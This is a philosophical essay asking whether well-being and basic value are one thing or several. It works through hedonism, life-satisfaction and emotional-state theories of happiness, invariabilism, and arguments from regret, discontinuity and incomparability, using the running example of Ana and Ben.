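The attitude theory seems the most promising of the three for a hedonist, because it explains the olives as well as the bath and the joke. However, it unifies pleasures by how people respond to their experiences, so Ana and Ben could be equally pleased without feeling at all alike.

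### Happiness as satisfaction with life

Even if pleasure is one thing, happiness may be something else. A friend who describes a year of parties might still hesitate when asked, "But are you happy?" This question is about what Heathwood calls happiness in life, which he distinguishes from episodic happiness, such as a dog's delight when a visitor arrives, and from a happy temperament. The classical utilitarians thought happiness in life was just more pleasure than pain. Daniel Haybron objects that the taste of a cracker can be pleasant without making anyone the least bit happier. Feldman replies that it does make them slightly happier. Haybron points out that even an intense pleasure or pain need not affect happiness. Heathwood gives the example of a person who has brief, severe headaches but has learned not to get upset by them.

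Many psychologists and philosophers instead take happiness in life to be satisfaction with one's life as a whole. For Elizabeth Telfer, a happy person is one who is pleased with her life as a whole. Sumner requires both a judgement that life is going well and a feeling of fulfilment. Each person applies their own standard, so Ana might judge her life by how much time she has to read, and Ben might judge his by how many people he could call on a Friday night.

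On this theory, happiness is the same attitude in everyone, directed at different lives and based on different standards. The different standards make amounts of happiness harder to interpret. Suppose Ana and Ben both rate their satisfaction at 8 out of 10. Ana asks little of life and has most of what she asks for, while Ben asks a great deal and has most of that. If satisfaction is a feeling, they may feel it equally strongly. If it is a judgement, each life comes close to its owner's ideal, but the scores do not show that the lives are equally good by any shared standard. People also use rating scales differently, which is a separate problem.

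Because the standard is the person's own, it can also change while her life stays the same. In Heathwood's example, Ailsa is satisfied with her life at noon and dissatisfied with it at midnight, having learned nothing new about it. The theory seems to imply only that her life was happy relative to noon and unhappy relative to midnight, not whether it was happy overall. It is also hard to apply to dogs, young children and adults who live in the moment, none of whom may ever consider their lives as a whole. One could appeal to the judgement people would make if they did, but a judgement can be a poor measure of how happy a life is. Someone with a high-powered career may sincerely say that her life meets her ideals, although she is anxious, annoyed or exhausted every day.

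Experiments raise doubts about what people base their judgements of life satisfaction on. Researchers asked patients to rate their pain during a colonoscopy without sedation and to rate the whole procedure afterwards. The later ratings mostly reflected the worst moment and the ending, and the length of the procedure made no difference. According to Heathwood, Ed Diener and colleagues found the same pattern when people assessed entire lives. In experiments that Norbert Schwarz published in 1987, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported more satisfaction with their lives as a whole. A pleasure theorist can say that the dime made them a little happier for a moment, but a satisfaction theorist has to say that it made them happier with everything or that their answers were wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on how well such old results hold up in larger samples,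 and the colonoscopy study tested memories of pain rather than happiness.

### Happiness as an emotional condition

Haybron himself proposes that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition. The cracker then makes no difference to happiness, because its taste usually leaves a person's emotions unchanged. One questionnaire that suits this theory, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, covers emotions such as enthusiasm, pride, distress and fear.

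The theory has to explain which emotions count towards happiness. Admiration is a positive emotion, but admiring someone does not obviously make a person happy. Heathwood also imagines a man on a subway platform who feels no emotion but is happy to see his train coming. Heathwood is unsure about this case, and it is only a weak objection to a theory of long-term happiness.

On this theory, whether Ana and Ben share one state depends on what makes an emotion positive. If it is pleasantness, the problem of the bath and the joke applies here too. If calm and exhilaration are positive for different reasons, "a positive emotional condition" covers several states. Comparing amounts is harder still. Some defenders count an emotion's intensity, how long it lasts, how deep it feels, how far it fills the person's mind, and how it affects their thoughts and behaviour. These features then have to be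 weighed against each other. If Ana's calm is deep but mild and Ben's exhilaration is shallow but intense, we cannot rank them without knowing how much depth counts relative to intensity.

Wayne Davis has proposed a formula that avoids classifying emotions. Take everything a person is thinking at the moment, multiply how strongly they believe it by how much they want it to be true, and add the results:

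H = b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ

Each b is a degree of belief and each d is a strength of desire, which is negative for things the person wants not to be true. Suppose Ana is certain that the working week is over, which she wants at strength 3, and half believes that it will snow, which she wants at strength 4. She gives a probability of 0.2 to her manager calling, which she wants at strength −5. Her happiness is (1 × 3) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.2 × −5) = 4. Heathwood thinks this formula is close to the truth about episodic happiness. It makes happiness the same state in different people, since it applies equally to Ben's thoughts about the party, but Ana's and Ben's totals are comparable only if a desire of strength 3 is the same in both. A person could also raise their total just by thinking of more pleasant facts at once, which may or may not be a fault.

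### One theory of well-being for every subject

Ana and Ben might differ in what happiness is for them without differing in what makes their lives good, since well-being may not consist in happiness. Eden Lin's *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) defends invariabilism, the view that the same theory of well-being is true of every being that has well-being. Variabilism is the denial of this view. Invariabilism is compatible with giving Ana and Ben different advice. A hedonist, for example, can apply one theory to both of them and recommend the cabin to one and the party to the other.

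Lin thinks that the differences between beings such as newborn babies, dogs and adult humans do not support variabilism, although it seems natural that what is good for them should differ as much as they do. As Frugé reports Lin's case, a single theory is simpler, and Lin finds no good explanation of why different theories should be true of different subjects.

The first of these reasons is modest, since a simple theory can be false. Lin has a more specific argument in *Sophisticated Theories of Welfare*. A sophisticated theory is one that requires advanced mental capacities, as a theory of well-being based on satisfaction with one's whole life would. The argument runs roughly as follows:

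1. Newborn infants can be well off, but they lack these capacities, so no sophisticated theory is true of them.
2. Suppose a sophisticated theory is nonetheless true of adults.
3. Someone's well-being could then fall from very high to neutral or negative simply because they had acquired a capacity.
4. It is implausible that acquiring a capacity could do this.
5. Therefore, no sophisticated theory is true of adults either.

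A warm, well-fed and contented child might become able to judge her life as a whole before she had formed any view of it. On the satisfaction theory, she would go from doing very well to not doing well at all, though she was as warm and contented as before. A defender could say that capacities develop by degrees and that the satisfaction theory comes to apply gradually. Her well-being would then fall over several years instead of all at once, but nothing bad in her life would explain the fall. The argument is convincing against theories that stop counting comfort once a person can reflect, but less convincing against a theory that keeps the infant's goods and adds others.

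Frugé notes that Dale Dorsey, a variabilist, accepts such changes in well-being on the grounds that the person's attitudes have changed. Dorsey thinks that what is good for a being must fit it, and that for beings with values, those values determine what fits. For beings without values, which he thinks include infants, something else determines it. Frugé objects that this does not explain what determines fit for infants, or why the answer changes as they grow up.

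Invariabilism also allows for several basic goods. In *Pluralism About Well-Being*, Lin (2014) argues for at least two. He starts from the claim that when someone feels a pleasure, her life gets better in one respect exactly when she feels it. He thinks the explanation must be that one of the basic goods can benefit a person only while she is feeling pleasure. If he is right, the list of basic goods is the same for Ana, Ben and a newborn baby, but it has more than one item.

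### What varies on Frugé's theory

Frugé agrees partly with each side by distinguishing the grounds of well-being from what connects them to value. Knowledge can make one person's life better and do nothing for another's, so he is a variabilist about grounds. The connection is always that the person values the thing, so he is an invariabilist about connections. A dog can value a full stomach but not free jazz, whereas the saxophonist Ornette Coleman could value both.

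Frugé's main reason is that what is good for people must engage them in some way. He thinks an ordinary desire theory does not guarantee this, even though it counts only what people want, because someone could have a desire and not care about living a life in which it is satisfied. If satisfying the desire were good for her anyway, simply because satisfied desires are good for people, her well-being would depend on a rule she did not care about. On his own theory, only what she values counts, and, unlike Sumner, he does not require her to experience it.

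Frugé's reply to Lin depends on a very undemanding idea of valuing, in which to value something is for it to seem good for oneself. He thinks babies and dogs can value warmth and food in this way without a concept of well-being. A child who comes to want love and knowledge as well can be harmed and benefited in more ways. This account handles the contented child better than the satisfaction theory does, because she still values being warm, and so warmth still contributes to her well-being.

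Frugé's monism then depends on whether valuing is one attitude. He says that it is, at the level of generality that ethics needs, and that only its objects become more complex. But a baby's liking for warmth and a scientist's commitment to the truth seem no more alike than enjoying a bath and enjoying a joke. If the two are different attitudes, there are several connections, and his theory is no longer monist even about these. He also counts only what people "really" value, after correcting for false beliefs and failures of rationality, so the question of whether such corrections bring in other values applies to his theory too.

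### Several concepts of well-being

Lin and Frugé both assume that there is one thing for a theory of well-being to be about. Mitchell and Alexandrova question this assumption. They distinguish constitutive pluralism, the view that well-being is one thing with several irreducible components, from conceptual pluralism, the view that there are several concepts of well-being, each suited to a different context. Guy Fletcher's view is an example of constitutive pluralism, and the components he lists are achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

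Mitchell and Alexandrova compare a palliative care nurse with an urban planner. The nurse may want to know whether a patient is comfortable, and the planner whether residents have parks and public services. The nurse would learn nothing useful about a dying patient by also assessing access to sports facilities. Mitchell and Alexandrova conclude that the two assessments are not fragments of one complete measure. All uses of "well-being" may share the idea of how someone is doing, but that idea is too general to determine what the nurse or the planner should look for.

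They find similar variety in the social sciences, where researchers use different definitions and measure them differently. Some of their examples are:

| What researchers take well-being to be | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| happiness | repeated reports of feelings during the day |
| satisfaction with life | the Satisfaction with Life Scale |
| satisfaction of preferences | household income and consumption |
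| quality of life | the Human Development Index |
| whatever the people studied take it to be | interviews and participant observation |

Fletcher explains the nurse and the planner differently. He thinks people in different contexts are interested in different aspects of a single thing. Comfort matters to the planner's residents too, but she can do little about it. This seems enough to explain the example, since two professionals can ask about different things even when the same things are good for the people they serve. Mitchell and Alexandrova reply that if the list of aspects is open-ended and each aspect means something different in each context, positing a single thing adds almost nothing. They also say that their view differs little from a sufficiently flexible list theory.

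The two views differ more when one decision involves several contexts. Suppose a city has to choose between funding a hospice and a park. The economist Richard Layard thinks policies are coherent only if a government judges them all by one concept. Mitchell and Alexandrova deny this, but their examples do not show how to compare a gain on the nurse's concept with a gain on the planner's.

### What makes different people satisfied

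Much of the economics of happiness uses a single measure, usually satisfaction with life, and a single equation. Mitchell and Alexandrova quote its standard form from Carol Graham:

Wᵢₜ = α + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

W is the well-being that person i reports at time t, x stands for facts about the person such as income or employment, and ε covers error and whatever the researchers have not observed. The coefficient β has no subscript for the person, so it gives a single estimate for everyone of how much reported well-being changes with x, even if the real figure is large for Ana and zero for Ben.

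Emorie Beck, Felix Cheung, Stuti Thapa and Joshua Jackson looked for differences of this kind in *Towards a personalised happiness approach to capturing change in satisfaction* (2025). They compared three models of how satisfaction with life relates to satisfaction with its parts. In the bottom-up model, being satisfied with work or health makes people satisfied with life. In the top-down model, being satisfied with life for other reasons makes people more satisfied with its parts. In the third model, each affects the other. According to UC Davis, Beck's university, the top-down model favours therapy or meditation over changes in circumstances, while under the two-way model either should help.

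The data came from more than 40,000 people in nationally representative panels in Germany, Britain, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Australia. According to The Jerusalem Post, they had answered surveys repeatedly for up to 30 years. *Where does happiness come from?*, an article on Earth.com, reports that the surveys asked about life as a whole and about work, income, health, housing and relationships. The researchers looked at the pattern within each person's answers over time, instead of estimating only one pattern for everyone.

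According to ScienceAlert, about half of the people showed mainly one-way associations, and about a quarter showed mainly two-way associations. Defeye (2025), in *There's no one-size-fits-all way to find joy*, divides the one-way group into people who fit the top-down model and people who fit the bottom-up model, each roughly a quarter of the population. Others showed no clear link between satisfaction with life and satisfaction with its parts.

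An average can hide this. Suppose the effect is purely bottom-up in half of a population and purely top-down in the other half, with a size of 0.4 in both. The average effect is then 0.2 in each direction, which looks like two-way influence even though nobody in the population has it. A government that relied on the average might expect better housing to make everyone a little more satisfied, when it would make half of them considerably more satisfied and the other half no more satisfied.

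The sample is large and the surveys ran for many years, so this is good evidence that people differ, but weaker evidence about causes. Nobody assigned the participants to better jobs or worse health, and a new relationship might raise someone's satisfaction with both work and life without either affecting the other. Even a person who answered every year for 30 years provides only 30 data points for estimating two directions of influence. Some people may therefore be in the wrong group, or may show no clear link because they gave too few answers.

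If the patterns do reflect causes, they are evidence that different things make different people satisfied, but not that satisfaction consists of different things in different people. The study's method assumes that satisfaction with life is the same quantity in everyone and measures what changes with it, so the results could not show that Ana's 8 and Ben's 8 were scores for different states. Even the bottom-up pattern has two explanations. Satisfaction with work might be a separate cause of happiness, or it might be part of happiness, as it would be on Richard Brandt's theory that liking particular aspects of one's life contributes to happiness in its own right. Scores for satisfaction with work and with life would rise together in either case.

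## Whether conflict, regret and incomparability show that basic values are plural

Surveys of satisfaction don't show whether there is one basic value or several, so pluralists usually argue from the experience of choosing. Deciding between a quiet weekend and a friend's birthday does not feel like choosing between two sums of money. People regret the option they gave up even when they chose well. They refuse some trades no matter what they are offered, and sometimes they cannot say which of two options is better. Pluralists think several basic values explain this better than one. A monist has to explain it with a single value that has many sources and perhaps many realisers.

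How values seem to people is weak evidence by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism takes the work of Gill and Nichols (2008) to confirm that people experience ethics as involving many values that apparently do not reduce to one. But people can be wrong about how many things there are. Jade seemed to be one mineral but is two, and the morning star and the evening star seemed to be two stars but are one planet. The encyclopedia's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* points out that people may judge badly, so a moral theory is not falsified when they fail to judge as it says they should. Philosophers in the Aristotelian tradition, who treat ethics as the study of human flourishing, have more reason to care about psychology. But even they would need to know what makes lives go well, and we cannot learn that by counting the values people think in terms of.

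### The experience machine

The most direct way to argue for pluralism is to take possible goods one at a time and ask whether each is good in its own right, as Ross did with his pairs of universes. For well-being, the best-known case is the experience machine, described by the American philosopher Robert Nozick in 1974, which would give a person convincing and pleasant illusions for the rest of their life. Suppose Ben could plug in and spend every night at a perfect party, among friends who do not exist. Some people judge that his life would be more pleasant but worse. If they are right, pleasure is not the only thing good for him.

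Multiple realisability does not help the hedonist here. Ben's pleasure on the machine might consist in exactly the same brain condition as his pleasure at a real party, and he has more of it. The hedonist has to say that the judgement is mistaken. Heathwood describes two explanations of the mistake. One is that people mistake very reliable means for ends, so friendship, which nearly always brings pleasure, comes to seem good in itself. The other, from Roger Crisp, is that it may be useful, for evolutionary or other reasons, to believe that friendship or knowledge is good in itself, even if the belief is false. But Crisp's explanation might equally discredit the belief that pleasure is good. Blum thinks that monists would need a much fuller account of why the judgement is so common and persistent.

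A desire theorist can accept the judgement and remain a monist. Ben wants friends, and on the machine he only seems to have them, so he does not get what he wants. To separate this view from pluralism, suppose instead that Ben cared only about how his evenings felt. The desire theorist would say that the machine was better for him, whereas a pluralist who counts friendship as a basic good would say that he had still lost something.

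The pluralist's verdict is much less obvious in this version. Peter Railton thought that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware, and that to deny this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Heathwood thinks the direct argument is weaker for well-being than for goodness without qualification, because goodness without qualification has no similar requirement. Eden Lin has argued that the pluralist still has the better explanations overall. But the experience machine by itself is a much stronger objection to hedonism than to monism.

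### Regret after choosing well

Michael Stocker gives the example of choosing between lying on a beach, which offers pleasure, and discussing philosophy, which offers a gain in understanding. In Heathwood's version, the gain would be modest and the beach very pleasant, so the beach makes for the better day. Someone who rightly chose the beach might still regret missing the discussion. But if she chose a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one, and the large one was better, it would make no sense to regret missing the medium one, because the large one contains everything that was good about it.

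Johnson (1996) explains why regretting a lesser good is puzzling. If it would have been irrational to choose the worse option, then to regret not choosing it is to regret not having been irrational. The puzzle disappears if the worse option was the best of its own kind. The discussion would have made for a worse day, but it would have brought more understanding. The argument for pluralism, adapted from the version that McIntyre (1996) sets out, is roughly as follows:

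1. It is rational to regret giving up a lesser good only if the greater good does not include it.
2. The greater good fails to include the lesser one only if they are different kinds of good.
3. It is sometimes rational to regret giving up a lesser good.
4. Therefore, there is more than one kind of good.

Stocker accepts that some conflicts come from ignorance or irrationality and so do not require plural values. He also rejects a related argument from weakness of will, which is knowingly choosing the worse option. David Wiggins had suggested that something about the worse option charms the weak-willed person, and that only a pluralist can explain this. Stocker answers that a hedonist could find the less pleasant option charming because it is unusual, without thinking that unusualness is a value.

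Hurka (1996), though a pluralist himself, denies the second premise. Hooker (1996) reports Hurka's example of a choice between giving five units of pleasure to one person, A, and giving ten to another, B. You should give B the ten units, but they do not include A's five, so you can regret that A got nothing, even if pleasure is the only good. If you had given B ten units instead of five, there would be nothing to regret, as with the milkshakes. Hurka says the same about pleasures at different times and pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy. He thinks we should care about every good in proportion to its value, so we should be more pleased about the greater good than sorry to lose the lesser one.

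The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes the reply that this is not a moral loss. For the hedonist, pleasure matters morally, but "pleasure for A" is not a further moral value. There is more pleasure than there otherwise would have been, so nothing is morally missing. You might feel sorry for A, but that is not moral regret. Johnson argues similarly that A's loss becomes rationally relevant only if we add something, such as that A deserves the pleasure just as much or is a friend, and that this introduces justice or friendship as a second good.

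Even if only the total determines what we should do, it doesn't seem to follow, as the rejoinder requires, that only the total can be a reason for regret. Suppose a rescuer can reach a boat with ten people or a boat with five. She should go to the ten, but the five deaths are still bad, for the same reason that it was right to save the ten. The rejoinder also matters less when the value is well-being. If Ana spends the weekend at the cabin and regrets missing the party, nobody supposes that her regret has to be moral.

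Stocker (1996) agrees that it can be rational to regret A's loss, but thinks this is because each person is a separate locus of value, which would make the theory pluralist. By contrast, he says, nobody could rationally regret seeing the film *Fargo* at one New York cinema rather than having exactly the same pleasure at another, although the two pleasures would be different instances. This is a good objection to the idea that any difference between instances is enough for regret, and the monist needs to explain why a difference in who gets the pleasure can justify regret when a difference in cinema cannot. One explanation is that when A misses out, someone is worse off than they could have been, whereas a change of cinema leaves nobody worse off. This explanation adds people to the theory without adding good-makers. On Hurka's definition, a theory is monist if it gives one uniform explanation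 of why all good things are good, and here the explanation is always that they are pleasant.

Stocker would reply that to count a theory's values, we must look at how it gets from goods to right acts as well as at the goods themselves. A theory that requires parents to give more to their own child than to a stranger gives different weights to the same good, and a theorist could hide any number of values in such weights. Hurka answers that our concern about who gets what has simpler explanations, such as that we value equality as a second good. That would also be pluralism, but with far fewer values than one for each person. He adds that concerns about distribution would not explain regrets about pleasures at different times or with different feelings.

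If regret always required different kinds of good, there would be an enormous number of kinds. Johnson, who is sympathetic to the argument, points out that someone can write the best paper possible and still regret not writing another. The two papers would then have to be different kinds of good, and so would any two holidays.

Heathwood shows more directly that regret does not favour several good-makers over one. The original example compared pleasure with understanding, so anyone who thinks understanding is good in itself will see a loss that the hedonist misses. But this repeats the direct argument for a second good, and regret adds nothing to it. To test regret, we should compare the pleasure of lying on the beach with the pleasure of discussing philosophy. Regret still seems reasonable because the two pleasures are so different, but it seems less reasonable as we make them more alike,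 until the choice resembles the one between the milkshakes. A monist can say that missing a very different pleasure is a reason for regret, just as a pluralist can say that missing a different good is.

McIntyre doubts that difference is enough. Suppose someone enjoys a novel by Edith Wharton more than she would have enjoyed a collection of Wharton's stories, but regrets missing the pleasure of reading a whole story in one sitting. A hedonist can say that this pleasure would have felt different, but not that it would have been better in any way. Regret that focuses only on this pleasure seems mistaken, because it ignores the greater pleasure of the novel. Hurka replies that the pluralist has the same problem. Someone who regrets missing the philosophy because it would have been better for her understanding also ignores something relevant, the pleasure of the beach.

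Heathwood and Blum both consider another response, that people regret having to choose, not the choice they made. Ana may regret that she cannot be in two places at once and mistake this for regret about going to the cabin. But if people tended to make that mistake, they would also make it about the milkshakes, since it might be a pity not to have both sizes, and they do not. Hurka's explanation avoids this difficulty because it does not require anyone to be confused.

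One basic value with many realisers can therefore explain regret, but only if the realisers differ in ways that people care about. If Ana's happiness would be calm at the cabin and exhilarating at the party, she could sensibly miss whichever one she gave up. If both evenings would feel the same and differ only in what happened in her brain, she would have no reason for regret, as with the choice of cinema.

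### When no amount is enough

James Griffin observed that well-informed people seem to prefer a limited stretch of very good life to a very poor life of any length. Crisp's example of a soul choosing between the lives of Haydn and an oyster involves the same kind of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls these gaps in value discontinuities. If friendship and doughnuts were good only as sources of the same value, it seems that enough doughnuts would be worth more than a friendship. Many people think that no number of doughnuts would be, so pluralists conclude that the two have different sorts of value.

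This argument assumes that additional doughnuts keep adding enough value to eventually match the value of a friendship. A monist can deny this by appealing to diminishing marginal value, where each further unit adds less than the one before. Suppose a friendship adds 20 units to Ana's well-being, the first doughnut adds 8, and each further doughnut adds half as much as the last. The doughnuts' total value is 8 + 4 + 2 + …, which never reaches 16. But diminishing value is not always enough. If the second doughnut instead adds 8/2, the third 8/3, and so on, each doughnut still adds less than the one before, but the total passes 20 at the seventh doughnut and grows without limit. So the monist must claim that the total value of doughnuts has a ceiling lower than the value of the friendship.

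Value could diminish because doughnuts give less and less pleasure, or because equal amounts of pleasure add less and less to well-being. The first is familiar, since people tire of doughnuts at one sitting. Not all pleasures fade this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that people may enjoy a tenth Johnny Cash song as much as the first. But we can remove this effect by supposing that Ana eats one doughnut a week over an extremely long life and enjoys each as much as the first. If she would still rather have the friendship, the monist needs the second explanation. The entry suggests that pleasures of taste get boring and so contribute less to well-being. If boredom makes the doughnuts less pleasant, this is the first explanation again. If it does not, something other than the amount of pleasure affects how good an experience is, which a simple hedonist cannot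 accept.

Griffin rejected the appeal to diminishing value. He thought an informed person may prefer a limited quantity of one good to an unlimited quantity of another, even if the second never "cloys" and each additional unit is worth as much as the last. This is a good objection to the hedonist, but it doesn't establish foundational pluralism, because Griffin presented it as an advantage of basing value on informed desire. If being wanted is the only basic good-maker, Ana's friendship can be better for her than any number of doughnuts because she wants it more than any number of them.

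Discontinuities also do not match differences between kinds of good. Many people would say that no number of pinpricks, each in a different life, could be as bad as a year of torture, although both are pain. Conversely, a pluralist might think that quiet and company are separate basic goods and still trade one hour of quiet for three hours of company, however much of each is involved. Different realisers do not produce discontinuities either. If calm and exhilaration both realise pleasure, and each hour of calm adds the same amount of pleasure, enough calm will outweigh any finite amount of exhilaration.

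Ruth Chang describes another way in which values may not simply add together. A life with more pleasure and everything else unchanged might be no better, because the pleasure is now out of balance with the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance is then itself a dimension of value, and that the additional pleasure has reduced it. Their reply preserves the rule that a gain in one respect, with no loss in any other, is an improvement. But a hedonist cannot use this reply, since balance would be a second good. The hedonist is more likely to say that unbalanced lives usually become less pleasant, and that people forget to exclude this effect when they imagine the example.

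### Incommensurable and incomparable options

Two things are incommensurable if there is no common unit in which to measure them. They are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Chang points out that people often confuse the two ideas, and that incommensurability does not entail incomparability. A geologist can find that diamond scratches quartz, and so is harder, without having a unit for measuring how much harder it is.

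Incomparability is also different from equality. Suppose Ana thinks neither the cabin nor the party would be better for her. If they were equally good, a slightly better breakfast at the cabin should make the cabin the better option. If she still thinks neither is better with the improved breakfast, they may be incomparable. Or perhaps one is better and she does not know which. Being unable to decide therefore does not prove that two options are incomparable.

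Heathwood explains that pluralists and monists both argue from incomparability, and that both assume it occurs if and only if there are several basic values. Pluralists argue that we sometimes choose between incomparable options, so there must be several basic values. Monists argue that if there were several, some choices would have no justification, and that since this never happens, there must be only one basic value.

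Plural values do not rule out comparison in general. They are linked to incomparability because asking whether you got more enjoyment or more understanding yesterday seems to make no more sense than asking whether the earth's speed is greater than its size. But even if we can't say which you got more of, one might still be better. Chang's "nominal-notable" comparisons set a trivial instance of one value against a great instance of another. In Heathwood's example, understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop. Closer cases might still be incomparable.

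A single basic value may not guarantee comparability either, if different things can realise it. If happiness consists of deep, mild calm in Ana and shallow, intense exhilaration in Ben, there may be no fact about who is happier, even if happiness is the only basic value. A desire theory could allow such incomparability within one person. Someone might want a hot bath for what baths are like and a doughnut for what doughnuts are like, and have no preference between them that settles which is better for her.

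Chris Kelly argues, by contrast, that even a radical pluralist, who thinks each good thing is good in its own way, must accept that all values are comparable. If something is good, we have reason to want it in proportion to how good it is. Any two desires are comparable in strength, so any two goods must be comparable in value. But this assumes that it is always fitting to want a good thing to some exact degree. Anyone who believes in incomparable values has reason to deny that, because they think there is no exact comparison between those values for our desires to reflect.

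The monist's argument also requires that choices between incomparable options be unjustified. Joseph Raz denies this. He thinks reasons usually make several options eligible, and we then choose the one we want, as someone might choose between a banana and a pear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that in a moral choice this looks like picking an option without a reason. The objection is less worrying when the choice concerns well-being. If the cabin and the party are incomparable for Ana, it seems reasonable for her to take either. Heathwood points out that both choices can be permissible without being equally good for her.

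### Whether a covering value is a deeper value

Blum classifies pluralists by whether they accept a common standard for comparing basic values. Radical pluralists accept no such standard. Some, including Isaiah Berlin in his earlier work, conclude that no reasoned choice is possible when basic values conflict. Blum objects that legislators constantly weigh liberty against equality and give arguments for their decisions, which would be pointless if every decision were arbitrary. Other radical pluralists, such as Thomas Nagel, appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for a wise person's ability to judge what to do without applying a rule.

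Blum asks what the wise person recognises. If she recognises that one option is simply better, he thinks there are two possibilities. Being better may always mean being better in some respect, as Thomson and Chang hold, in which case there is nothing for her to recognise. Or one option may have more goodness in Moore's sense, which Blum counts as monism. But Moore's theory has one value property and several basic good-makers, so it is a foundational pluralism on the definition adopted here. A pluralist of that kind can say that the wise person judges how much goodness each option has, although this does not explain how she does it.

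Moderate pluralists accept a common standard, which Chang calls a covering value. This is a broader value that has the conflicting values as parts and determines how much each one counts. In her example of two candidates for a philosophy post, the covering value is philosophical talent. Chang thinks many covering values, such as the one we use to weigh justice against mercy, have no name. Stocker similarly suggests that we might compare the beach and the discussion by asking which makes for "a more pleasing day" or "a day that is better spent".

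A covering value would threaten pluralism if it were more basic than the values it covers. Blum replies, as he did about philosophical talent, that the narrow values ground the broad one, so the broad one is less basic. He extends this to a possible "super-covering value" that includes all the others. If we ask why a department should choose on philosophical talent and not musical talent, the answer seems to be that this is best, all things considered.

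Blum's answer is right about some covering values, but we have to check each one. A covering value is a deeper value if it explains why the things it covers are good, and not merely how they compare. Stocker's two phrases differ in this respect. If the beach and the discussion are good because each makes the day more pleasing, then pleasure explains why they are good, and this is hedonism. Saying that each makes the day better spent does not explain why either is good, since a day is well spent only because it contains good things. "Best, all things considered" does not explain why things are good either. In the terms used for Moore, it is a value property and not a good-maker. Heathwood suspects that pluralists who appeal to such standards may only be introducing a value property under another name. That would be a problem for a radical pluralist who denies that good things share a value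 property, but not for a pluralist about good-makers.

Pluralists still have to explain where the weights come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the analogy of a martini, which is by definition a certain proportion of gin and vermouth. If philosophical talent were likewise defined as a certain proportion of originality and historical knowledge, the definition would rank the candidates without explaining why that ranking mattered. Chang argues that the values and the circumstances cannot determine the weights by themselves. For example, whether it matters that a victim who needs help is far away depends on what else is at stake in the choice. She concludes that what matters in a choice has some further content. If that content explained why prudence and morality are worth caring about, it would be a deeper value. If it only determines how they rank, pluralism survives,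 but the weights need a separate explanation.

A monist who distinguishes higher from lower pleasures faces a similar problem. Blum calls this view moderate monism, because it gives the single value a quality as well as a quantity. He suggests that a full understanding of the nature of pleasure would explain why five units of one pleasure outweigh five units of another. Until someone provides that understanding, the moderate monist can explain the weights no better than the moderate pluralist can.

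### Respect, love and promotion

Christine Swanton and Elizabeth Anderson argue for pluralism on the grounds that it is right to respond to good things in different ways. We promote some, and respect, love, protect or preserve others. Swanton thinks a monist can explain these differences only by differences in how much value things have. A very valuable painting and a very valuable friend might then call for the same response, which seems wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Anderson's example, parents should not think of their love as directed towards an "aggregate child collective", as though they could sacrifice one child for a sufficient gain to another. Anderson thinks they should give each good its due without ranking the goods on a common scale.

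Monists can explain more than Swanton allows, because different sources of one value can need different treatment. Ana protects the quiet of the cabin by leaving her phone at home, but she would soon lose Ben as a friend if she treated him as a supply of pleasant evenings. A hedonist can tell her to love Ben and protect the quiet, and can explain both by their contribution to happiness. This explains why the responses are useful, but Swanton and Anderson think they are also appropriate in themselves. If so, the hedonist's explanation is incomplete.

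A refusal to trade one thing for another does not show that there are several basic good-makers. A parent's two children are presumably valuable for the same reason, and yet the parent may not trade one for the other. Someone who respects honesty might refuse to tell one lie in order to prevent two, although all three would be lies. In both cases, there may be a single reason why the things matter and a further principle that forbids adding up their value. Such principles give us good reason to doubt that we should always maximise value, but weaker reason to think that there are several kinds of good.

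### Whether one value explains more than a list

Monists argue that a bare list of values leaves its items unexplained, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Ben Bradley for this argument. Pluralists can reply that the hedonist's choice of pleasure is equally unexplained.

This reply works against a monist who demands an explanation for every value, but less well against one who only wants to leave fewer things unexplained. If friendship, knowledge and pleasure are all basic goods, three facts about goodness have no further explanation in terms of value, while the hedonist has only one such fact. Both must also accept that nothing else belongs on the list. The pluralist can say that a longer list is worth having because it fits our judgements better. As Heathwood observes, a pluralist who says this concedes that the length of the list counts somewhat against the theory.

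Patricia Marino does not make that concession. She denies that explanations with fewer principles are better for that reason. If there are several values, an explanation that mentions several is better because it is true. This does not help someone who is still trying to find out how many values there are and hopes that simplicity is a guide. Marino's stronger point is that we have no particular reason to trust simplicity as a guide in ethics. When Newton explained falling objects and the orbits of planets by one law of gravity, astronomers could test the law against new observations. A hedonist who explains the value of friendship and knowledge by pleasure can test that explanation only against the judgements about cases that pluralists already dispute.

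Monism may not even be the more economical theory. Blum argues that economy matters only for things that have no ground. If natural facts ground the value of friendship and knowledge as well as the value of pleasure, a pluralist posits no more ungrounded things than a monist does.

Hurka uses simplicity more cautiously, to choose between a moderate list of goods and Stocker's view that each person's pleasure is a good of a different kind. He thinks that if two theories have the same implications, we should prefer the simpler one. But hedonism and a list that includes friendship have different implications about whether Ben loses anything by spending his life among imaginary friends.

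## Adding up well-being when people realise it differently

Even if happiness is the only basic value, a decision that affects both Ana and Ben requires some way of combining her happiness with his. The table gives illustrative figures for one weekend, assuming a common scale on which 4 stands for the same amount of happiness in either of them.

| | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the cabin | 8 | 4 | 12 |
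| Both at the party | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Ana at the cabin, Ben at the party | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Both at a half-loud gathering | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If they have to spend the weekend together, the cabin has the higher total, because Ana loses more at the party than Ben loses at the cabin. If each can go where he or she is happier, the total is 14.

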